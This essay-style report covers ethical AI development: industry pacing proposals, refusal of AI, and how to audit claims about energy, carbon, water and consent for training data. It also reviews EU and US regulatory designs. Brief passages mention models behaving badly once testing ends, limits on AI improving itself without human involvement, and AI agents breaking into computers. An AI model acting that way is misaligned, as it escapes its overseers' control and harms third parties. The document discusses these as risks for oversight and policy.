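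Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and signed the statement, followed it with two essays. In September, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because cartels do this too.

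On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
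- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. A much stronger model might have to wait before helping to build the next one, for 60 to 90 days according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

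According to Stanton, Amodei wants a law because he thinks a single careless company could endanger everyone, even if the others are careful. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait of its own and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. This is evidence against the strict version of the impossibility argument, because a leading developer has chosen to wait. But the delay is only weeks long, and a developer far behind its rivals might find even that hard.

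None of the five principles concerns data workers' pay, carbon emissions or consent for training data. This is roughly what we would expect from the payoff table, because developers would also suffer from a catastrophe, while other people bear most of the harm from low wages and dirty air.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote. If testing cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue from a developer with sales of $50 billion, but 40% from a start-up with sales of $50 million. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the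 race. A limit on everyone's speed could help it keep its lead.

The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule can help the company that proposes it and still protect the public. Some supporters also have no AI products to sell. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws call coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei's rules are for frontier developers, so most of them would presumably not apply to a firm that adapts a small model for its own use. That answers much of Sacks's objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Extending the rules to those models would bring back the problem of fixed costs.

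By early December Congress had passed none of this, and the companies had only a voluntary accord, signed at the White House in September.

### Refusal and abolition

Some critics think the better response is not to use AI at all. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, Bender describes someone who ran a role-playing game and used an image generator to draw the characters. Arguments about stolen art, data workers and energy made no difference to this person, who was swayed instead by her point that every use strengthens the case for training the next model and building the next data centre. She compares AI to plastic, which is now so common that avoiding it takes a lot of time and money. AI is still easier to avoid, so she thinks refusing it now is unusually powerful.

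People also refuse AI as members of a profession. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, by Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026), discusses 419 qualitative researchers who rejected generative AI for interpretive work, partly because of environmental harm and the exploitation of workers in the Global South. They also argued that AI can't make meaning and that interpretive research is a distinctly human practice, so cleaner power and better wages wouldn't persuade all of them.

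Bender concedes that individual choices won't solve a systemic problem, and Karhu and colleagues make a similar point about leaving individual researchers to resist a handful of corporations. Refusing all AI also gives developers no reason to improve, because careful developers lose as many customers as careless ones. Refusal has more force when people act together and control something developers need. Bender praises organisers in Tucson who blocked a data centre linked to Amazon, and Hao cites the Hollywood writers' strike. Collective action can be slow, though. Hao met activists in Chile who had spent years, unpaid, fighting a planned Google data centre that would draw on a public water source during a drought.

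Abolition would extend the refusal to everyone by banning the largest models, or generative AI altogether. A ban could prevent harms that money can't repair. VandeHei and Allen report that even some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might get ahead, that the benefits of AI are great and that developers can build it safely. METR's review leaves room to doubt his confidence about safety.

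Abolitionists can't rely too heavily on the argument that competition makes ethical development impossible. If governments are too weak to make every developer follow safety rules, they will also struggle to enforce a ban, because a company that defied the ban alone would have the whole market to itself. Violations of a ban might be easier to detect, though, because a gigawatt data centre is harder to hide than an hour of unpaid work.

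### Reform from inside

Amodei justifies staying in the industry by arguing that competition can spread good practice, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In the payoff table, this would mean that care attracts enough staff and customers to outweigh its disadvantages.

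This is Amodei's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for issues that scarce engineers care about. It is less likely to raise wages in Nairobi, unless engineers start turning down jobs over those wages. Amodei also admits that although a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, leading speeds up the whole field and adds to the danger of a race he wants to slow.

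### Public and cooperative development

Hao's favourite alternative is Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in New Zealand. It had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policy nearly wiped out, and wanted learners to be able to use them. Few people had both the skill and the time to transcribe the recordings, so the station built a speech-recognition tool. It consulted the community throughout on whether people wanted the tool and how to design it, and promised never to give the data to large technology companies.

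The station could take time over consent and turn down offers for its data because it didn't need to beat a rival. A public or cooperative developer of a general chatbot would have less freedom, because its users could leave for a better commercial product and governments race one another too. Community control also protects members better than outsiders. It lets Māori speakers decide what happens to their recordings but gives no say to the people who mine the metal for the station's computers.

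### Building less

Building fewer and smaller systems would reduce mining, emissions and noise together, without anyone having to price each one. Hao wants countries to start from the problems they need to solve instead of copying Silicon Valley. She points to the non-profit Climate Change AI, which has documented specialised models that help run electricity grids, buildings and traffic. African groups such as Masakhane have worked on AI for African languages.

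A small model isn't necessarily ethical, since its builder can still copy private data or underpay labellers. Building less would also mean giving up whatever only large models can do, which might include finding new medicines, and some data workers would lose their jobs. Because of the rebound effect, efficiency alone won't lead developers to build less, so someone would have to set a limit and decide which uses matter most. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. These limits would apply to how capable a model is, though, so developers could stay below them while building as many data centres as they liked.

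## Checking claims about energy, carbon, water and training data

Fines deter careless developers only if someone can catch them, and careful developers need a way to prove their care. Inspectors can at least interview data workers about how a firm treats them. To check claims about electricity, water and training text, they need records, most of which are held by the companies making the claims.

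| Claim | Evidence that would prove it | Who holds it | How it can be true but misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training used 50 GWh | Meter readings and computing logs | The data-centre operator, the electricity supplier and the developer | It counts only the chips, or only the final run |
| We use 100% clean power | Hourly records of use and generation | The company and its power suppliers | Solar power at noon offsets gas power at midnight |
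| We use little water | Monthly intake and discharge at each site | The operator and the water utility | A company-wide average hides one site in a desert |
| We had permission for our data | A list of files with their sources and terms | The developer, and licensors for their own contracts | The seller of a licence didn't own the rights |

### Energy

Suppose a developer says that training a model took 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The training ran for 90 days at a site that can draw 100 megawatts (MW). If the site ran at 70% of its capacity, it used 100 × 0.7 × 24 × 90 megawatt-hours, or about 151 GWh. The developer's figure is about a third of that, so the difference needs explaining.

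There may be an innocent explanation, since the rest of the site could have been running older models for users. But the developer may also have left out the electricity used for cooling or trial runs. If the final run accounted for about 37% of the 151 GWh, as it did of BLOOM's emissions, it would have used only about 56 GWh.

Computing logs can settle the matter, because the software that runs a large cluster records which job used which chips and for how long. If a chip and its share of the servers and cooling draw 1.2 kilowatts, 50 GWh would run about 19,000 chips for 90 days, while 151 GWh would run about 58,000. An inspector could check the logs to see how many chips were working on this model. The developer could edit its logs, but they would still have to match the electricity meter, which often belongs to another company. The utility's meter doesn't record power generated on the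 site, so at a place like Southaven the inspector would also need the gas bills.

People without access to a site's logs or meters can use satellite images, building permits and planning documents to estimate how much power it could use, based on the number of cooling units and the size of the substation. Thermal images show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, published aerial thermal images in which 33 of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis site were hot.

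These methods reveal a site's capacity much better than its electricity use. A 100 MW site can't use more than 216 GWh in 90 days, so an outsider could reject a claim of 250 GWh. A claim of 50 GWh for the whole site would imply that it averaged 23% of capacity, which would be odd for such expensive chips. But an outsider couldn't tell whether the site had used 130 GWh or 170 GWh, or which model the electricity was used for.

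Outsiders know even less about how much energy one answer uses. Bahi's database of 134 estimates includes figures from only three developers: Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. OpenAI's came from its chief executive, who gave an average of 0.34 watt-hours without explaining how it was calculated. Only three of the 134 estimates include carbon emissions, and only four include water use. Even in Google's careful study, Bahi found that the text and a table give different carbon and water figures for the same narrowly measured request.

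### Carbon

Market-based accounting lets a company match its electricity use with clean power over a whole year. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts day and night, and its owner buys the output of a solar farm that generates 300 megawatts for eight hours a day. Both amounts come to 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, so the owner can claim 100% clean power. But for the 16 hours when the farm generates nothing, the data centre takes 1,600 megawatt-hours from the grid. If gas plants supply that electricity and emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they emit 640 tonnes a day, and the data centre's power is 33% clean when matched hour by hour.

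The owner can fairly reply that the farm's surplus goes to other customers. If it replaces coal power at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it avoids 1,440 tonnes a day, more than twice what the gas plants emit. If the grid already has more solar power than it can use at noon, the surplus avoids almost nothing, but the annual claim is still 100%.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for counting company emissions, has proposed that large companies match their electricity use with clean power every hour, from sources that could plausibly deliver it to them. Most companies could continue to match annually, and existing long-term contracts would get special treatment.

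GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for the proposal among nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Only 22% of respondents and 12% of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the result partly reflects the views of those who would have to pay.

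Their main objection is that if clean-power claims become expensive, companies may buy less clean power, so a more accurate rule could lead to higher emissions. Supporters reply that hourly matching would direct money towards what grids lack, such as batteries and power at night. Some want to go further and count only newer projects. Others would give companies credit for cutting emissions on coal-heavy grids where they have no operations. Gavin McCormick, who runs the non-profit WattTime, thinks this approach could be cheaper and do more good.

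In July 2026 GHG Protocol's board asked its experts to work on several alternative methods. The organization had planned a second consultation in 2026 and a final standard in 2027, and Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) repeated those dates after the results came out. But GHG Protocol's chief executive declined to give Trellis a timeline, and STX Group, an energy trader, doesn't expect the standard before 2028. The delay matters because some companies are waiting for clear rules before they sign new contracts for wind and solar power. In *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight* (2026), Worland writes that chief executives still become guarded or quiet when he raises the subject.

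A company can publish its hourly share without changing what it buys. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now but will require large energy users to disclose how close they come to it. Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour, using certificates described in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026). Other large developers could presumably do the same, since data centres meter their power continuously.

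Even perfect matching of electricity use with clean power leaves out a company's emissions from other sources, such as vehicles, construction and hardware. Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power, but its emissions still rose (Holder, 2026, *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*). Google's overall emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite its purchases of renewable energy (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*).

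### Water

A meter on each pipe can measure how much water a site takes in and how much it returns. The operator has these readings. The local utility usually knows how much it supplied, and a regulator may know how much the site pumped from a well or discharged into a river.

Accurate averages can still mislead. A site that averages one million litres of water a day might use 0.4 million for nine months of the year and 2.8 million in the three hottest months, when the river is lowest. Averaging across a company's sites can obscure even more. If nine sites use no water and the tenth takes three million litres a day from a shrinking aquifer, the average is a harmless-looking 300,000 litres per site.

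Some companies also promise to put back more water than they consume. They may do so by restoring a wetland in another river basin. That could be worthwhile, but it doesn't replace the water taken near the data centre, so residents there need monthly water figures for that site.

### Permission for training data

A developer that had permission for its data should be able to show where each file came from, when it collected the file and on what terms. For a web page, it would need a copy of the site's robots.txt file from the day of the crawl. For a book, it would need the contract and some evidence that the seller owned the rights.

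Other people have parts of this evidence. A website's logs show which crawlers visited, but not whether a developer trained on what they collected. A publisher knows which books it licensed to a developer but can't tell whether the developer got others from a pirate library.

The wording of a claim can also mislead. "Publicly available" data can include pirated books, since anyone can download them. A promise not to train on customers' data may apply only to business accounts. "Licensed" pictures may come from a photo site whose members accepted its terms years before image generators existed.

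Fairly Trained, the non-profit that certifies models trained with permission, requires a company to describe its licences and data sources, how it checks that suppliers own the rights, and how it records the data used for each model. Reviewers then assess the written submission. Their review can reveal that a developer has no system for checking rights, but it can't show that the files on the developer's servers match the ones in the submission. An auditor could check this by picking a few hundred files from the servers at random and asking for the paperwork behind each.

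Customers often don't check either. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people in Ireland and Britain who worked at companies using AI. Ten complained that they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith, and two said that auditors face financial pressure to sign off. The researchers found the participants through their own networks, so the numbers don't show how common these problems are. However, auditors of clothing factories are known to face similar pressure.

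### Testing a model for a particular text

An author who can't see the records can try to test the model. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and it usually predicts a passage slightly better if it has trained on that passage. In a test called membership inference, the author therefore feeds in a passage, measures how well the model predicts each token, and treats unusually good predictions as a sign that the passage was in the training set.

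However, a model can predict a text well without having been trained on it. The text may be a romance full of clichés, or a famous speech whose quotations were in the training data. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several of these tests on models whose training data was public, and in most cases the tests did little better than guessing. Large models are usually trained on a text only once or a few times, so it leaves a faint trace. Some earlier tests had seemed accurate because they compared old texts in the training set with newer texts outside it. They were probably detecting the age of the writing.

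Even a better test would produce many false accusations if most books weren't in the training set. Suppose a developer trained on 100 out of 1,000 books, and a test detects 30% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 30 books correctly and 45 wrongly, so a flagged book has only a 40% chance of having been in the training set.

Authors who plan ahead have a better chance of showing that a model was trained on their work. A blogger could invent 1,000 odd sentences, publish a random half of them and keep the rest private. If a later model predicts the published half consistently better, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the model was probably trained on the blog. However, she may have to repeat each sentence many times before it has a detectable effect, and developers' filters remove repeated text. She also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services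 don't reveal. The method can't be applied to a novel that a developer has already copied.

The clearest evidence that a developer trained a model on a text is the model reciting a long passage of it almost word for word, as ChatGPT did with the German song lyrics. Even then, the developer may have taken the text from someone else's website rather than the author's. If a model recites nothing, that doesn't show the text was left out of its training data, since the developer may have trained it to refuse.

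### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy each model consumed, or to estimate it from the computing they used. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

Developers must publish a summary of their training data. They must use a six-page form that covers public and private data sets, crawled pages, users' data and AI-generated text. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

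Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found four, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on up to 242 points. The first version of Apertus, the Swiss model, got an A for transparency. Phi-4 got a D, partly because Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

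A good grade means that the developer filled in the form clearly and completely, not that its answers are true. Bria, which says it trains its image models only on licensed data, had little to explain and got a B+, but nobody checked its answers against its files.

The AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The whistleblower channel may be most useful for checking claims about training data, because the engineers who built a dataset know what is in it. By October, critics were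 complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Since 2024, a separate EU rule has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. The public can see only national and EU-wide totals, so residents can't look up a nearby data centre. The reported figures cover each data centre's whole workload, so they don't show how much energy was used for any one model.

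California's training-data law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their data sets on their websites. The summary must list the sources or owners of the data and state whether it includes copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law requires only a "high-level summary", so a few vague paragraphs might be enough, and it sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

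### Falling disclosure

Developers have been publishing less even as these laws take effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have compiled since 2023, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Ten of the 13 disclosed nothing about their main models' energy use, carbon emissions or water use, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

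Part of the fall comes from changes in the index, which added low-scoring companies and made some questions harder. But some companies did become more secretive. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gave figures for energy and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74%.

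Google is among the ten despite its study of Gemini's energy use, because the index covers the final training run. The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, so a company with very high emissions could earn full marks by reporting them honestly.

When companies publish little, people rely on outsiders' guesses. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, trace how rough estimates of AI's environmental impact lose their caveats as journalists and researchers repeat them. One example is the outdated figure of 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request. Secrecy can hurt developers too, because a company with a low footprint can't easily correct an exaggerated estimate without publishing its own figures.

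### Trade secrets and inspectors

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A rival who knows which chips a training run used and how much electricity it took can estimate how much computing it involved. A detailed list of data sets would reveal choices that took years of experiments, and data licences often forbid developers to publish the licence terms.

These reasons don't cover everything developers keep private. Hiding a list of pirated books used in training protects a developer from lawsuits more than from competitors. Competitors could also learn little from a site's total water use. The city of The Dalles in Oregon went to court in 2021 to stop The Oregonian newspaper from seeing how much water Google's data centres used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. The city gave up in 2022, and the records showed that Google was using more than a quarter of its water. Google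 has continued to build data centres since then, and it now publishes water figures for individual sites.

A developer can show inspectors, in confidence, information that really would help rivals. An inspector could read the electricity bills, compare them with the computing logs, check a sample of training files and publish only whether the developer's claim was accurate. Financial auditors and tax inspectors already handle company secrets this way. IBM is the only company in the index that lets outsiders such as auditors see its training data, and its example suggests that such access is practical.

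A weakness of confidential access is that the public has to trust the inspector, as it did with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. That trust is easier to justify if a regulator, rather than the developer, picks the inspector and if the inspector can publish findings without the developer's approval.

A novelist also can't learn from a verdict on the whole collection whether the developer used her book. An inspector with access to the training set could search it for her title and a few distinctive sentences, then tell her the result without revealing what else it contains. Such a search would be far more reliable than testing the model from outside. It could still miss a badly scanned copy, and it would work only if the developer had kept the data and given the inspector all of it.

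## What an ethical development regime would require

Inspection only works as part of a regime, meaning a set of rules and the institutions that enforce them. An inspector can tell a novelist that her book is in a training set, but the developer owes her nothing unless a rule gives her a claim, and it can do the same with its next model unless someone can punish it. A complete regime would have seven parts: coverage, minimum standards, measurement, inspection, remedy, penalties, and a public decision about the harm that remains.

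The order in which a regime introduces its duties matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules for listing duties that have to be introduced in sequence. The blueprint's audits and risk evaluations depend on methods that nobody has developed yet.

### Which developers the rules cover

The FRONTIER Act, one of three AI safety bills proposed by members of the US Congress, sorts developers by size. In the July version, the lowest tier covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. For a "very large" developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending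 threshold is $10 billion. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below it.

Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, or about a third of the threshold. The threshold may be a sensible place to start worrying about catastrophes. But Meta trained Llama on pirated books, and an author's complaint about that doesn't depend on how many calculations the training took.

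Each rule should apply to the developers whose activities could cause the harm it addresses. A developer would be responsible for data work if it buys any, for a site if it uses more than perhaps 10 megawatts there, and for consent if it releases a generative model. Bans on piracy and unpaid work would apply to everyone, while regular reports and inspections could be required only of developers with at least $50 million in revenue. The rules must also cover suppliers, or developers could avoid them by outsourcing the work. The regime would also need to set standards for the companies it covers.

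### Minimum standards

The table lists candidate standards. The third column shows what people with very different moral views already accept, and the last column shows what they still dispute.

| Harm | Candidate standard | Widely accepted | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Publish location-based emissions for every model and site. Pay $200 a tonne for electricity not matched, hour by hour, with clean power the developer helped to add | Honest figures | The price, and whether to cap total use |
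| Local water | Publish monthly use at each site. In the driest month, take at most 2% of the supply left after household needs | Households come first | How to divide the rest |
| Local air | Get a permit and fit the best available controls before any turbine runs | Obeying pollution law | Whether neighbours may refuse a plant that complies |
| Wages and contracts | Pay a living wage that counts dependants, for all hours including waiting. Match contracts to the project, and pay three months' wages if it ends early. Let workers refuse distressing tasks and discuss their conditions | The legal minimum wage, safety and pay for every hour | A living wage where people would accept less |
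| Consent to data | Use no pirated copies. Respect refusals in any clear form. Pay for books through a collective licence with an opt-out. Ask before using private messages | No piracy, and protection for health records and children's details | Payment for copying that is already lawful |
| Release | Block harmful uses that are foreseeable and easy to prevent. Let outside testers check for severe risks and delay a release | Blocking sexual images of children | How much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and who may accept it |

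Some of these numbers are placeholders. A hydrologist should set the water limit for each basin, since 2% may be trivial for some rivers but ruinous for others. The carbon price depends on how much weight we give to people who aren't born yet. Developers should also publish estimates of embodied emissions, but charging for them would have to wait until chip makers release better data.

The living wage is the clearest case of a contested standard. Someone who accepts the non-worseness argument will see nothing wrong with paying a willing worker less, while Ruth Sample's account of exploitation requires something close to a living wage. People on both sides can accept that a worker should be paid for the hours she spends waiting at her screen. Governments have also moved some way towards agreement on platform work. In 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted protections for platform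 workers that the Business and Human Rights Centre (2026) described as a landmark.

A government could enact the requirements in the third column first and debate those in the fourth later. That would leave out much of what critics want, but it would forbid the pirate libraries, the unpermitted turbines and the unpaid hours.

### Measurement and inspection

If each company chooses its own way of measuring, it can appear to meet almost any standard. The regime therefore needs a single measurement boundary for energy that covers the whole data centre and any on-site generators. It also needs common formats for payslips, water readings and lists of training files.

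Methods exist for measuring things such as wages and electricity use, but nobody can yet measure well whether a very capable model would behave badly once testing ends. The American safety bills concentrate on that behavior, which is the hardest thing to measure. A regime could begin with wages and electricity while researchers work on the rest.

Independent inspectors then have to check the records. The regulator would choose them, pay them from a fee on all covered developers, and publish their findings. The inspectors would interview workers without their managers present. Workers, residents and authors should be able to request an inspection, because they often know of a problem long before a regulator does.

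### Remedy and penalties

Finding a problem can make things worse for the people it affects, as it did for Sama's workers when Meta left. A developer should therefore have to help fix a violation at a supplier before ending the relationship, a duty modelled on the Bangladesh Accord. The developer should also guarantee the supplier's debts to workers.

The remedy depends on the harm. Underpaid workers need back pay, and a family beside a power plant needs quieter and cleaner equipment there and perhaps payment of its medical costs. An author needs a fee or the removal of her book from the next model's training data. Carbon payments have no identifiable recipients, so they should go into a public fund that pays for emission cuts and helps poor countries adapt.

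Requiring only remedy is a weak deterrent because a company that gets caught pays no more than it already owed. The July version of FRONTIER sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order. These fines concern catastrophic risk, but if the same amounts applied to pollution, even the higher fine might be worth paying to run the Southaven plant, which could power computing that brings in about $19 million a day. The lower fine would use up the yearly revenue of a $50 million start-up in 50 days. Fines should therefore rise with revenue, and the regulator also needs the power to stop the activity.

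### Who decides about the harm that remains

A developer that meets every standard still emits carbon, uses water and exposes the public to some risk. If the regime ends with penalties, any company that can afford them can break the standards, and nothing limits the total damage a company does while complying. The regime therefore also needs someone to decide whether a project's benefits justify the harm and risk that remain once the standards are met.

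FRONTIER's July version would have licensed verifiers judge, among other things, whether the expected benefits of a very large developer's model outweigh its catastrophic risk. This covers only half of the fair-benefit test, because the definition has no condition about who gets the benefits. Each developer would also hire the verifier that judges its model.

Elected bodies should make decisions about AI development at the level where people bear the harm. A town or county can decide about a data centre's noise and water use before construction starts. A national body can decide about the release of a powerful model, and governments would have to decide together about risks that cross borders. In each case, the developer would publish who gains, who loses and which benefits wouldn't exist without the project. BusinessGreen's *UN scientists call for responsible AI ecosystem to tackle technology's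 growing footprint* (2026) reports that UN scientists have asked for something similar at the local level. They want governments to include AI sites in energy planning, water governance and land-use permits.

Without a formal decision, protest settles the question. According to a count cited by Wilson and colleagues, more than 140 activist groups in 24 American states together delayed or stopped $162 billion worth of data-centre projects in two years. Some of those projects probably should have failed. But protest favours places where people have time and lawyers, and tends to push projects towards places where they don't.

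### Four published designs

Casilli's end-to-end ethics covers the production process most broadly. Its most distinctive feature is a right for data workers to refuse to contribute to systems they consider ethically problematic. A labeller could decline to mark faces for a surveillance system, for example. Most labour standards protect workers from poor conditions, but this right also gives them some influence over what their work is used for. It would be of little use to workers who would lose their income by exercising it, so it needs the contract standards too.

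Casilli also distrusts voluntary ethics, citing a study of 169 ethics documents that found practical tools, such as checklists, in only 39. The tools' designers had left out key groups, and no outsider audited the results. But his own proposal specifies no figures and no enforcer, so it is more useful for checking whether a regime is complete than as a regime itself.

Wilson and colleagues make six recommendations about a model's data, which they call Data PROOFS: provenance, resource-awareness, ownership, openness, frugality and standards. Developers would record where data came from and how much energy and labour it required, and users rather than platforms would own their data unless they agreed otherwise. Frugality means training on a small, well-chosen part of a collection when that works nearly as well as using all of it. Since companies have little reason to do this voluntarily, they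 propose a corporate data tax, which would also raise money for data workers and the people the data came from.

Dataset size is an awkward basis for the tax. By the paper's estimate, storing Hugging Face's public datasets used about 1 gigawatt-hour, a twentieth of the energy used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Its estimate for copies on users' machines is over 2,000 gigawatt-hours, but that assumes people keep a tenth of all downloads for three months. Size is also a poor guide to harm, since an hour of traffic video takes up far more space than a thousand medical histories. It would be better to tax emissions directly and to charge directly for the use of people's work. The recommendations on provenance and openness don't have this problem.

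*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) contains the strongest environmental rule. A model must pass three "gates" at each of four stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. A metric gate tests for problems such as bias and toxicity, a governance gate checks legal rights and consent, and an "Eco gate" compares carbon and water use with a budget. If a model fails the Eco gate, software automatically blocks its release, even if the model is accurate and fair.

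Catapang gives an example budget of 50 kilograms of emissions per million requests. Google's median text request, at 0.24 watt-hours, would cause about 92 kilograms per million on the average American grid and 10 on the French one. The same model would therefore exceed the budget in the United States and meet it in France, as it should under a carbon budget. But a budget per request doesn't limit total emissions. A service that grows from 20 million requests a month to 200 million would still pass, with ten times the emissions. The framework also mentions monthly budgets for a whole organisation, which would account for that growth.

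Catapang acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework yet. The company sets its own thresholds and could choose lenient ones. The checks on the people who rate answers cover their diversity but not their pay.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are better on remedy. They give governments a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies a responsibility to respect human rights throughout their business relationships, and victims access to a remedy. A company that caused or contributed to a harm should help to put it right. If the harm is only linked to its products through a supplier, the company should use its influence over the supplier but needn't provide the remedy itself.

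Suppose an outsourcing firm pays its workers less than the legal minimum. The developer contributed to the harm if the price it paid was too low to cover legal wages, but is only linked to it if the price was high enough and the firm kept the difference. The developer has an incentive to claim that the firm kept the money, and the workers can't check because they can't see the contract. For wages, a simpler rule is that the developer pays the workers first and then tries to recover the money from the firm.

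### What the law reaches

The Guiding Principles aren't binding, but they inspired the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, which makes due diligence a legal duty. The rights it protects include an adequate living wage, and it covers pollution and excessive water use that damage people's health or water supply. As written, it comes closer than any other law in a major legal system to requiring ethical conduct throughout the supply chain.

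The EU then narrowed the directive. It originally applied to European companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Changes that negotiators agreed in December 2025 raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Non-EU companies are covered only if their turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. The changes also removed the duty to adopt a climate plan and the EU-wide rule on civil liability, capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and postponed compliance to July 2029.

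Google, Microsoft and Meta are still large enough for the directive to apply, but a European developer with 2,000 employees is not, whatever its revenue. The directive also mainly covers harms upstream in the supply chain, not how people use a finished product, so it could help a labeller in Nairobi but not a woman depicted in a fake image made with Grok.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares FRONTIER with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

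- FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- MONITOR is a licensing law. A developer would need approval before it could release an advanced model.
- SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside companies, and models would have to meet government safety standards. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow.

SAFE AI also contains the most useful remedy, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Someone whose computer an AI agent broke into could sue. The women in the Grok pictures probably couldn't, since the model did what its users asked. Representative Jacobs, one of the sponsors, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and states could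 go further. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the proposal's measures would start only after 18 months.

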